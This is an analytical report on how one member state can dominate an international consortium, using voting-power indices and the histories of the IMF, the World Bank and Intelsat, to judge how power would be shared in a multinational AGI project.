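# How one state can control an international technology consortium, and what this implies for a multinational AGI project

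## What it means for one member to control an international body

Governments have often worked together to build or run technologies such as communications satellites, particle accelerators, an experimental fusion reactor and airliners. In several of these ventures, one country contributed far more money or expertise than the rest, and its partners argued over how much say that should give it. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose a similar joint venture for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work at least as well as people. If several states built AGI together, would they share power over it, or would one state control a project that was joint only in name?

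Governments are already setting up international AI bodies. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty for an organisation that China had proposed and will host (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Two months later, 21 countries and the European Commission raised the possibility of a new international body to supervise the most capable models, but neither the United States nor China had signed their call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The only one of the three plans that involves building AI jointly is a research laboratory, which seven European states and the Commission announced on 2 December. They will pool public computing capacity and private investment for it (Élysée, 2026, *L'Europe lance EFAI*).

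The philosopher William MacAskill argues that partners in a coalition of democracies will restrain the leader. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, he writes that before joining, partners "will likely demand that checks and balances are built into the project", because each fears that another will disempower it. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), adds that if one government turns authoritarian after the project is founded, others with some real control over the project can oppose that government. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue more generally, in *How legal safeguards stabilise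 power relations in international organisations*, that institutional rules can help to balance power between members, and they resist the conclusion that international organisations are puppets of the great powers. All these arguments assume that the leader needs its partners enough to make concessions to them.

The other answer is that the leader keeps the decisions and gains legitimacy. Its partners' signatures make its choices look joint, so outsiders find them harder to reject. MacAskill's own plan gives this view some support. He counts greater legitimacy among the advantages of an international project over a purely American one, yet he would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, and he writes that the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI". (He regards this as necessary for American participation, and would set stricter rules for the largest decisions.) World trade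 talks offer a precedent. The World Trade Organization, like its predecessor, the GATT, makes decisions by consensus, on the principle that sovereign states are equal. Richard Steinberg's 2002 article on both bodies, *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy". It found that the United States and the European Community nonetheless dominated agenda-setting, and that states closed negotiating rounds by bargaining from power.

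### Control, dominance and dilution

A consortium is a body in which several states, or entities they name, jointly own or run a technology, facility or service. The entity may be a company, as when a government hands its share in a satellite system to a telephone operator. This report also discusses the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and military commands. They are not consortia in this sense, but a strong state can use some of the same means to control them, and scholars have studied them closely.

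The dominant member of an international body has far more votes, money, technology or force than any other, but it does not necessarily control the body. A member has control when it can get the outcome it wants even if most other members want something else. This idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. *Studying Power*, published by Who Rules America, recounts that Weber saw power as the chance of realising one's will even against the resistance of others.

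In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it anyway. His example is a student who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher asks politely, the chance stays the same, so the teacher's power by that means is zero. If the teacher threatens to fail the student, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so the teacher's power by that means is 0.98. For a consortium, the number to subtract is the probability that the partners would have done what the leader wanted without pressure from it.

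Dilution is a lasting fall in the dominant member's ability to get its way against the others. A single defeat is not dilution, and neither is a smaller share of the votes if the member keeps winning by other means.

### Why a unanimous vote proves little

Counting votes may not show who controls an international body, because many bodies hardly vote, and when they do, the members often all vote the same way. At the IMF, the chair of the executive board normally announces the "sense of the meeting" instead of holding a ballot. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* defines this as a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry it if a vote were taken. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the board very seldom votes formally, and that its written summings-up give the majority view, with members weighted by their financial quotas, along with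 minority views. An apparent consensus may therefore rest on an unspoken count of unequal votes.

The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states pass laws, does record votes, but the records mislead in another way. About 80 percent of the adopted measures that did not require unanimity received no votes against. According to Novak (2014), in *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*, governments that disliked a proposal assembled a blocking minority before the vote to extract concessions, and the presidency tried to break it up. Governments that saw they would lose usually stopped objecting, because the press and voters at home would treat a recorded "no" as a failure of negotiation. Novak (2013), in *The Silence of Ministers*, adds that formal voting harms the bargaining by revealing who the opponents are. Novak also reports an unwritten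 rule that the presidency does not outvote a big member state against its will, so such a state can win before any vote. A unanimous result may therefore mean that everyone agreed, that the losers kept quiet, or that a large state had already got its concession.

Even a long record of divided votes can give a wrong picture of who has influence. Dahl pointed out that a senator who guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it, will top any ranking by votes won, though he influences nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A "satellite", a senator who always follows one powerful colleague, ranks as high as that colleague. In a consortium, a small state that always votes with the leader would likewise look as strong as the leader. The leader might also be the chameleon, if it quietly drops every plan that its partners dislike.

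An actor can also get what it wants for years through luck, because others happen to want the same thing. *Power and Luck*, an essay on the political theorist Steven Lukes's website, gives the example of the Taliban, who were lucky for a time because their interests were compatible enough with American ones. The essay also discusses the political scientist Keith Dowding's test for telling power from luck, which is to hold everything else in the situation fixed, imagine different preferences, and ask whether the actor would still succeed.

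### The conflict case

That experiment sometimes occurs in history as a conflict case, meaning a decision on which the dominant member and most of the others demonstrably wanted different things. For each case, we ask what the dominant member wanted that the others opposed, who prevailed, and through which channel.

Evidence of what each side wanted, such as negotiating instructions, draft texts or letters, must date from before the decision. Dahl gives the example of a company president whose top officials instantly obey every new policy, although the head of the sales department proposed each policy to the president first. Someone who had only a list of the decisions would attribute them to the president, because only the order of events reveals the sales department's role. It is easy to make the same mistake about a consortium where one member's staff write the proposals and an international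 board approves them.

A single conflict is weak evidence of overall control, because a member may control some subjects and not others. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954 followed their votes. Warren Magnuson tied for first on foreign policy but ranked near the bottom on taxes. Similarly, a state might decide who builds a consortium's equipment but have little say over who may join.

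The test can also miss control when it is most complete, because partners who expect to lose may never make a proposal, which leaves no conflict to find. The absence of conflict is therefore poor evidence of either shared power or domination.

A state can get its way in a joint body through at least eight channels, and it may use several at once.

| Channel | How it can give one member control |
|---|---|
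| Votes | Votes follow money paid or use made, so the largest payer can carry or stop a proposal |
| Management | One member's company or agency drafts proposals, places contracts and runs the system day to day |
| Bottleneck inputs | Only one member can supply something the consortium cannot do without, and it sets conditions |
| Site and contracts | The facility stands on one member's territory, under its laws, and its firms win much of the work |
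| Reserved posts | By custom, the top job always goes to a national of the same state |
| Informal exceptions | The others let the leading state override normal procedure when it cares greatly |
| The political board | Government delegates direct or overrule the technical staff |
| Command | Officers of one state give the orders under an international mandate |

Formal rules govern only some of these. In *Controlling Institutions*, the political scientist Randall Stone argues that informal exceptions arise because the leading state can do well outside the body, so it cannot credibly promise to obey an unfavourable rule when it cares strongly about the result.

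### Blocking a decision and initiating one

A member may be able to stop the others from acting without being able to make them act. The sociologist James Coleman measured these two powers separately in a mathematical analysis of voting, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). In *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (2002), the economist Leech restated Coleman's measures and applied them to the IMF.

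Take a body with n members. Each can vote for or against a proposal, which gives 2ⁿ possible outcomes. Let W be the number of outcomes in which the proposal passes. Now pick one member and let S be the number of combinations of the other members that would fail without its votes and pass with them. Coleman's measures are then:

- the body's power to act: W / 2ⁿ
- the member's power to prevent action: S / W
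- the member's power to initiate action: S / (2ⁿ − W)

The calculation treats every outcome as equally likely. This is unrealistic as a forecast, but it is meant to isolate the power each member gets from the voting rule alone, regardless of what the members want.

Suppose a consortium has one member with 40 votes and four with 15 each. Their yes and no votes can combine in 32 ways. If a proposal needs 51 votes, it passes in 16 of them, and the large member's votes are decisive in 14. Its power to prevent and its power to initiate are both 14/16, or about 0.88. If the threshold rises to 85 votes, the body can do much less, because a proposal passes in only 5 combinations, all of which need the large member. That member's power to prevent is now complete, at 5/5, but its power to initiate has dropped to 5/27, or about 0.19. Each small member's power to prevent has risen from about 0.13 to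 0.6.

Something close to this happened at the IMF, where the most important decisions require 85 percent of the votes. Leech calculated that at this threshold the United States has total power to prevent action but, like every other member, almost no power to initiate it. In 1943, when the Americans were asking for a threshold of four fifths, the lead British negotiator, John Maynard Keynes, wrote that the rule would limit the changes the United States could obtain as much as it would help it stop changes it disliked. The Americans preferred the veto, which Leech attributes to their distrust of the new bodies.

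In Coleman's scheme, a dictator is a member that can reach the voting threshold alone, so its power to initiate action and its power to prevent action both equal one. A state with 52 percent of the votes is a dictator wherever a simple majority decides. A veto over new decisions does not make a member a dictator, because it only lets the member block them. A fire alarm is at the other extreme, since any one member can set it off and none can easily prevent it.

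The power of a veto also depends on what happens when no decision passes. If a programme needs approval every year, a veto can end it. If work continues until the members vote to halt it, a state needs only a veto to keep it going. A conflict case should therefore record whether the dominant member stopped or started something, and what the other members were left with when there was no agreement.

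### What the documented cases can support

This kind of evidence exists only where people kept records and someone has since studied them. This report uses Intelsat, the satellite consortium; CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva; and the Soviet-led institute at Dubna because they meet that condition, so they are not a random sample of international bodies. Open disputes leave more records than quiet deference does, so the evidence overrepresents partners who fought back. Consortia that never formed because partners refused the leader's terms left no minutes, though they might have been the clearest examples of a leader demanding too much. If the dominant member won seven of ten documented conflicts, we could not infer that it had a 70 percent chance of winning the next one.

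## Weighted votes and vetoes at the IMF and the World Bank

Votes are the easiest channel of control to measure, because the rules and vote counts are public. The IMF and the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, both weight members' votes, mostly by the money each has committed. The United States has the most votes in both, though far fewer than half.

### How the IMF counts votes

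Every IMF member has a quota, which sets how much money it must commit to the Fund. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and sets its share of any special drawing rights (SDRs) the Fund issues. SDRs are the reserve asset in which the Fund keeps its accounts. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

Ethiopia, for example, has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). Of these votes, 3,007 come from its quota and 1,452 are basic votes, which raise its share from 0.06 percent of the quotas to 0.09 percent of the votes. The United States gets the same 1,452 on top of nearly 830,000 from its quota. Because the 190 other members get them too, its share drops from 17.4 percent of the quotas to 16.5 percent of the votes.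 For decades basic votes fell as a share of all votes, because quotas grew and the number of basic votes did not. In 2008 the members agreed to increase them and, as the IMF explained at the time, to protect their share of the total, which is now about 5.5 percent.

The quota formula also dates from 2008. It combines four measures, each as a share of the world total: GDP (Y), openness to trade and payments (O), the variability of receipts and capital flows (V), and official reserves (R). A member's calculated share is proportional to

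(0.50 Y + 0.30 O + 0.15 V + 0.05 R)^0.95

The exponent moves a little weight from large economies to small ones. The GDP figure is a blend of 60 percent GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

The formula guides bargaining over quotas but does not bind members, who normally apply it only to new quotas. Researchers at Boston University calculated the effect of applying it to all quotas. The United States would fall to 13.99 percent of the votes and lose its veto, while China would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. The researchers call this a non-starter in current negotiations. They also object to the formula because market exchange rates understate the size of emerging economies and the openness measure counts some cross-border flows twice.

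Measured by GDP alone, the United States has too few votes, because it produces about a quarter of world output. On this measure, the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), written for the US Congress, classes both the United States and China as underrepresented, China more so than any other member. Whether the US share is too large depends on the measure used, so members argue about the quota formula as hard as about the quotas themselves.

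An executive board of 25 directors runs the Fund's daily business. In 2020 eight countries, among them the United States, China and Japan, each had their own director, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2020), a campaign group that monitors both bodies. The other members formed constituencies, each of which shared a director. Two directors represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which gained another seat in 2024. A director must cast all of a constituency's votes the same way, so a country that disagrees with its director cannot have its own votes counted on the other side. Canada shares a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean states, and it has more votes than the other eleven combined.

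### Why 16.5 percent is a veto

The decisions that matter most to the Fund's structure require special majorities, meaning thresholds above one half. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts the American share of the vote at 16.49 percent. The power this share gives the United States depends on the threshold.

| Votes needed | Examples at the IMF | What the United States needs to block |
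|---|---|---|
| A majority of votes cast | Loans to individual countries, most daily business | Allies with about 33.5 percent, if everyone votes |
| 70 percent of all votes | The interest rate on the Fund's loans, suspension of a member's voting rights | Allies with just over 13.5 percent |
| 85 percent of all votes | Quota increases, new SDRs, amendments to the Fund's charter (which also need three fifths of the members) | No allies |

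If every member except the United States votes for an amendment, the proposal gets 83.51 percent of the votes and fails, because it needs 85 percent. The charter does not name the United States, and any group with more than 15 percent of the votes can also block an amendment. Germany, France, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands together have about 17 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14 percent, so they need one more sizeable ally.

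The United States holds between 15 and 16 percent of the votes at the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the World Bank's main lending arm. Amending the Bank's charter requires 85 percent, so the United States has a veto there as well, by a narrow margin. Increasing the Bank's capital requires only 75 percent, so American votes alone cannot block an increase.

In 2018, however, the United States got its way on a capital increase without a veto. AFP's *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018) reports that the shareholders approved the increase after Washington backed a package that limited lending to higher-income borrowers such as China and charged them more. The Bank's president said that China and the other middle-income countries did not like the higher charges but accepted them because the Bank would have more to lend. China also gained shares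 and votes. The two sides clearly disagreed about the price of loans, and the United States prevailed, probably because it could withhold money.

### Shares of votes and shares of power

A member's share of the votes can differ widely from its chance of deciding the result. In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure the difference. A winning coalition is a group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member has a swing in each winning coalition that would not have enough votes without that member. (S in Coleman's measures is the number of a member's swings.) The Banzhaf index is a member's swings divided by the total swings of all members.

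Take four members, A with 40 votes and B, C and D with 20 each. With a simple majority, a proposal needs 51 votes, and eight coalitions can win:

- A and one other member have 60 votes. There are three such coalitions, and each fails if either member leaves.
- A and two others have 80 votes. There are again three, and each fails only if A leaves.
- B, C and D have 60 votes, and the coalition fails if any of them leaves.
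- All four have 100 votes, and the coalition survives any single departure.

A therefore has six of the twelve swings, and B, C and D have two each, so A has half the power with 40 percent of the votes.

If the threshold rises to 85, A and two others fall short with 80 votes, so a proposal passes only if all four members support it. Each member then has one swing and a quarter of the power on this index, even though A has the most votes. Of the 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes, eight passed a proposal under the lower threshold, but only one does now. The index doesn't reflect this drop because it measures only how power is divided among the members, and their shares always add up to one.

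Dennis Leech calculated the index for the IMF as it stood in 1999 and found that the United States' power over ordinary decisions was considerably greater than its 17 percent share of the votes.

The United States has more power in simple majority votes than its share suggests, because the votes of many smaller members tend to cancel each other out. As a rough calculation with today's shares, suppose that each of the other 190 members votes by tossing a coin. On average, their yes votes come to 41.8 percent of the total, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The United States decides the result whenever their yes votes come to between 33.5 and 50 percent, which happens about three times in four. Japan, with 6.1 percent of the votes, decides it about one time in six. The United States has less than three times Japan's votes but more than four times its chance of being decisive. Under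 the 85 percent rule, fewer than one combination of votes in 10,000 would pass a proposal.

The result depends heavily on who votes with whom. European Union members hold about a quarter of the IMF's votes. If they always voted together and everyone else still tossed coins, the American chance of being decisive would drop from three in four to a little over one in five, with no change in American votes. This suggests that partners can dilute a leader's control by organising among themselves. The index also leaves out who drafts the proposals, how much each member cares, and what money a member can withhold, so it would have captured none of the American leverage over the World Bank in 2018.

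### How the veto outlived the votes behind it

When the Fund began, the United States had nearly a third of the votes, and the highest threshold for a decision was four fifths. The American share then shrank as new members joined and other members grew richer. A member needs more than 20 percent of the votes to block a four-fifths majority, but the thresholds rose before the American share fell to that level.

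In 1969 the first amendment to the Fund's charter required 85 percent of the votes for general changes in quotas and for issuing SDRs. The six countries of the European Economic Community had pressed for this threshold for SDRs because together they held more than 15 percent of the votes and wanted a veto of their own. A second amendment, in force from 1978, extended the 85 percent rule to charter amendments when the American share was falling toward 20 percent. The World Bank raised its threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 percent in 1989, as Japan's share grew and the American share declined.

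The Congressional Research Service describes the decline in the US voting share as a choice. The United States accepted a smaller share to make room for new members and to reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto. It now needs allies with a third of the votes to carry ordinary decisions, up from less than a fifth, but it gave up almost no control over the Fund's rules.

### Five years of waiting for Congress

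In December 2010 the Fund's board of governors, on which every member sits, agreed to double the quotas, from about 238.5 billion to 477 billion SDRs. The package would move 6 percent of quotas and votes to emerging and developing countries, with the largest gains for China, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). It also included an amendment to make all the directors elected, which needed 85 percent of the votes. The quota increase could not take effect until the amendment did, so the whole package needed US approval.

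The Obama administration had helped negotiate the package and supported it, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. A loss of American power does not easily explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service told legislators in *IMF Reforms* (2015) that total American commitments would not rise, because the new quota would replace money already promised to a supplementary fund. The United States would lose a small part of its voting share but keep its veto. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016.

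This is an awkward example of conflict because the United States was on both sides. Its government had agreed with the other members, but its legislature delayed them all without having to vote against anything. A state with a veto can block a decision because of a domestic quarrel that has little to do with the international body, and its partners then have no one there to bargain with.

Partners can respond by founding another institution. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, many observers believe that China acted partly out of frustration over votes at the older institutions. China has 26.4 percent of the votes in the new bank, and the most important decisions require 75 percent, so China has the same kind of veto there that the United States has at the IMF.

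### The reviews in 2026

The members must review quotas at least every five years. In December 2023 they ended the sixteenth review by raising every member's quota by 50 percent, which left the shares unchanged. According to Context.ph's *IMF executive board green lights proposal boosting member country quota contributions*, many members would have supported realigning the shares as well. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, point to American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role. Several European countries would also have lost votes in a realignment, so the United States, the dominant member, need not have been the decisive obstacle, even though the outcome looks like a win for it.

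Even this increase has stalled. It takes effect only when members with 85 percent of the quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the United States was not among them. The other 190 members cannot reach 85 percent on their own, because they hold only about 82.6 percent of the quotas. They can extend the deadline for consent, which takes only a majority of the votes cast. In May 2026 the board extended it again, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

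A parallel condition gives more participants the power to block the increase. The increase comes with a cut in the New Arrangements to Borrow, a reserve credit line that 40 participants provide, and participants with 90 percent of the credit must consent to the cut. Any participant with more than 10 percent can therefore block it. Japan provides 18.39 percent, so it also has a veto under this rule, but it has consented. The United States is one of the two participants that had not consented by October 2025.

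Both the Biden and the Trump administrations asked Congress to approve the increase, but the Treasury spending bill that passed in March 2026 left it out. Approval should have been easy, since the US Treasury says the increase has no budget cost and supporters stress that the United States would keep its veto, as in the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that some Republicans think the increase favours China because it comes with a promise to revise the shares later. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would let the United States consent to another 41,497.1 million SDRs, half of its present quota. On 14 October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

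The delay has done limited damage so far, which may be one reason it has lasted. The IMF judged in late 2025 that it had enough resources, because most of the countries that lend to it directly had extended their loans. Six had not yet ratified their extensions, which reduced its lending capacity by about 2 percent. The Fund still works without the reform, so the other members have little reason to offer Congress anything for its consent.

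The larger harm is to the seventeenth review, which is meant to reconsider the shares themselves. In 2024 the members promised to develop possible approaches to realignment by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) noted that they later postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The IMF published these Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026. Under them, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but no single review should change any member's share excessively. The members agreed to work on a new formula because they no longer agree on whether the 2008 formula meets its own criteria. Under the last principle, all members should carry out agreed reforms promptly.

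Nordquist and Christoph expected the seventeenth review to conclude in 2028, and called it the first chance since 2010 to shift votes substantially. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 Wrap-up* (2026) points out that the review cannot conclude until Congress approves the sixteenth. Bessent has also said that the United States wants later reviews to start from how much money the Fund needs, and any realignment to follow a new formula. At the World Bank, a review of shareholdings ended in April 2026 without realignment because too few members supported issuing new shares. The next review is due in 2030.

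## Intelsat under Comsat: when the largest member's company is the manager

At the IMF and the World Bank, the United States has the most votes, but an international staff drafts the proposals and runs daily business. Intelsat was the consortium that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. There, from 1964 to 1973, a private company that represented the United States, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), cast most of the votes and, as manager, also drafted the proposals and ran daily business. Comsat's partners then used a renegotiation to end its majority, its veto and eventually its job as manager.

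### Why the leader wanted partners

The United States could have built the satellite system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Comsat raised $200 million in its share sale and had ordered the first satellite before any partner signed. The paper traces the choice of an international system to the Cold War. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race but behind in communications satellites, so the US government saw a chance of a quick victory. It also wanted to be the first to bring satellites to developing countries, and it expected that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a system for rich countries only. Imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled the propaganda victory, and satellites are of little use without ground stations in other countries.

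Congress created Comsat in August 1962. It had considered bills for ownership by the telephone companies, by the government and by a mixture of investors, and chose the mixture (Shifflet, 1985, *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*). Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half the shares and the public the other half. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors. Comsat was supposed to make a profit and to represent the United States abroad, and these two duties later conflicted.

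Comsat and the US government first disagreed over the form of the agreement. Richard Colino, who helped negotiate it for the government and joined Comsat in 1965, described the dispute in Seavey's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985). Comsat wanted ordinary commercial contracts with foreign telephone operators and no treaty. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because he thought a single global system would need a strong political commitment from governments. The negotiators therefore wrote both a treaty between governments and a commercial agreement, which each government could either sign itself or leave to its telephone operator to sign.

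The United States preferred to negotiate with a small group because it was faster, and expected developing countries to accept the terms later. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) records that its delegation met Canada and a conference of 22 European governments in Rome in February 1964. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, and at Rome they proposed sending one group to the United States to negotiate for their conference, according to Chayes, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. Forethought writes that they had considered threatening to build a rival system, but European technology was not good enough. This left them with a poor outside option (what a member could achieve by leaving or never joining), so they settled for rules that favoured the United States and a commitment to renegotiate them within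 a few years.

Even so, Comsat's own board nearly rejected the deal. Colino, who was not in the room, had heard that the government flew directors to the meeting on National Guard planes to make up a quorum, and that Comsat's chairman threatened to resign unless they approved it. The treaty took effect on 20 August 1964.

### The arithmetic of 61 votes

The voting rules are in the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, which Her Majesty's Stationery Office published in 1966. An annex lists 19 countries, each with a quota that set both its share of the costs and its votes. Comsat had 61.0 of the 100 votes according to the annex, though Forethought gives 60.1. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each.

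The quotas came from forecasts of the long-distance telephone traffic that satellites might carry in 1968. Forethought points out that the forecasts included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American quota, and with it the American share of the votes, because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico were counted.

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee made the decisions. Article V required it to try to agree unanimously. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for most matters, so Comsat could pass them with its own votes, as long as partners with 8.5 votes were present to make a quorum.

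Fourteen kinds of decision had a higher threshold. They needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, for a total of 73.5 at the start. These decisions included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, user charges and Comsat's pay as manager. For some of them, the margin dropped to 8.5 votes if the Committee had not agreed after 60 days.

| Type of decision | Votes needed in 1964 | Votes Comsat needed from partners | Could the Europeans block it together? |
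|---|---|---|---|
| Anything not listed | A majority of votes cast | None | No |
| The fourteen listed matters | 73.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches for the first two phases, after 60 days | 69.5 | 8.5 | No |

Comsat could block any decision, because its partners together had only 39 of the 100 votes. A listed decision needed 73.5 votes, 12.5 more than Comsat had. Even Britain had fewer than 12.5, so Comsat needed at least two partners to pass one. The European members had 30.5 votes between them, and if they all refused, Comsat could gather at most 69.5.

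After 60 days, 69.5 votes were enough, so Comsat needed only 8.5 from other members. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, which add up to exactly 8.5, so Comsat and these three could proceed even if all of Europe objected. The match was probably deliberate. Britain had 8.4 votes, just too few for Comsat to rely on Britain alone. The 60-day rule covered only the first satellites and the step to basic global coverage, which the members planned for 1967. Europe could still block decisions on later satellites.

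If each of the 18 partners voted by tossing a coin, a proposal that Comsat supported would get the extra 12.5 votes about five times in six, and the extra 8.5 about nineteen times in twenty. On Coleman's measures, Comsat had complete power to prevent a listed decision, and its power to initiate one was about 0.7 even before the 60 days ran out. A threshold set a little above the leader's own votes therefore gives the leader far more control than the IMF's 85 percent rule gives the United States.

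When new members joined, everyone's quota shrank in proportion. But Article XII(c) limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17 percent, so Comsat was certain to keep its majority for as long as the interim rules lasted. Its quota could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent.

Newcomers could even weaken Europe. Comsat still needed only 12.5 votes from other members as its own quota fell, and it now had more countries to ask. Once newcomers from outside Europe had about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply all 12.5. A proposal could then pass against every European member without the 60-day wait. The newcomers would first need a seat on the Committee, which was open only to members or groups with at least 1.5 percent.

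### What the manager's job added

Article VIII made Comsat the manager, subject to the Committee's policies and decisions. The Special Agreement, the commercial half of the deal, set out Comsat's duties. Comsat drafted the yearly programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, carried out the studies and design work, and operated the system. It chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. Members paid their contributions to Comsat, which recovered its costs from the common fund and received a fee.

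The Committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but Comsat chose which bid to submit for approval and provided its own evaluation of the others. Partners with enough votes could reject the contract, but they could not make Comsat choose another firm, because instructing the manager required a majority of the votes and Comsat held that majority. Comsat had also made some choices before the partners joined. The agreement obliged them to pay their share of what Comsat had spent before August 1964 and to recognise the contracts it had already signed.

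Most of the Committee's decisions were unanimous, so the votes are a poor guide to how the partners felt about this. Colino, who was for a time Comsat's deputy representative on the Committee, gave Seavey a much less harmonious picture. Every paper came from the manager. Comsat's staff usually told members what they had already done, although they could have asked for objections first and still kept the veto. The Committee's rules of procedure reserved the chair for Comsat's representative. Colino drafted new rules that provided for free elections to the chair, but Comsat's leaders refused them for about two years.

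Around 1968 the members asked for an outside review of the management, which the consultants Booz Allen carried out. Seavey, who had read the study, said the consultants found that members felt bullied and ignored. Colino called this completely accurate.

Colino also described two conflicts over money. The partners accused Comsat of giving unnecessary work to its own laboratories at the consortium's expense. Colino said that they were right, and that most of the time Comsat got them to pay. The partners also suspected that Comsat had designed the fourth-generation Intelsat IV satellites so that it could reuse the design for Comstar, its own satellites for the American market. Comsat denied this, but Colino said that the suspicion was correct and that Comsat got Comstar more cheaply because Intelsat had paid too much. The Intelsat contract was large enough to need partners' votes, so some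 of them must have approved it based on the manager's papers.

This evidence comes from an insider who admitted to misconduct on his own side, which makes it more credible. But it is one man's memory from some fifteen years later, when he was head of Intelsat and had quarrelled with Comsat in that job. Without documents from the time, neither case fully meets the standard for a conflict case. The figures on research partly support him. Outside contracts received only 13 percent of the research money in 1968, but their share reached 50 percent by 1972 after other members applied pressure. The partners could therefore change the manager's behaviour on a subject they cared about, though it took years.

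Figures for total spending are harder to interpret. By about 1972 the United States provided 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, and 92 percent of Intelsat's spending took place there. Article X contained a weak form of fair return, the principle that contracts should go to members roughly in proportion to what they pay. It applied only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. American firms may have made the best offers, since they had started earlier and could draw on NASA's research, but a manager that favoured firms it knew would also have produced a high American share.

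### The renegotiation of 1969 to 1971

Under Article IX, the Committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. It had to consider, among other things, an organisation with a general conference and an international staff. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for new rules by January 1970.

This renegotiation is the best case of conflict in Intelsat's history to study, because documents from before the decision record the American position. The US government's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (October 1967) offered to cap any member's share of the votes at 50 percent and to require a two-thirds majority for all decisions of substance. This was a partial concession, because the United States would have needed nearly 17 percent of the votes from its partners to pass a decision, instead of 12.5 percent. But it would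 have kept its veto, since a member with half the votes can always block a two-thirds majority. The paper also named Comsat as manager. Replacing it would have required two separate votes, and the United States could have blocked both.

Papers from February 1969, a week before the conference opened, repeated these positions. They also opposed giving Intelsat a legal personality, which would let it own property and sign contracts itself. Comsat's lawyers warned that legal personality for Intelsat might cost Comsat several million dollars a year in tax. They said some partners wanted it in order to "reduce the dependence on and influence of Comsat", and they saw the same motive behind the proposals for an international manager.

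Delegates met in Washington for four weeks in early 1969 and again in early 1970, when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. A working group turned it into a draft, and a third conference approved the text in May 1971. The INTELSAT agreement (1971) differed from the American proposals on almost every point about control.

| Subject | Rules of 1964 | American position, 1967–69 | Agreement of 1971 |
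|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61 percent, never below 50.6 | At most 50 percent | At most 40 percent |
| Important decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 | Two thirds of the votes | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Assembly of all members | None | A majority of members with two thirds of the shares | Two thirds of the states voting, with one vote each |
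| Manager | Comsat | Comsat "for the foreseeable future" | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Legal form | Joint venture | Joint venture | Separate legal person |

A board of governors replaced the Committee. Each governor's share of the vote depended on how much the members that governor represented used the satellites, and most purely domestic traffic no longer counted. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the vote. Any excess was split equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest most in proportion to their existing shares. If the United States had been entitled to 52 percent on a board of 20, each of the other 19 governors would have gained about 0.6 percentage points.

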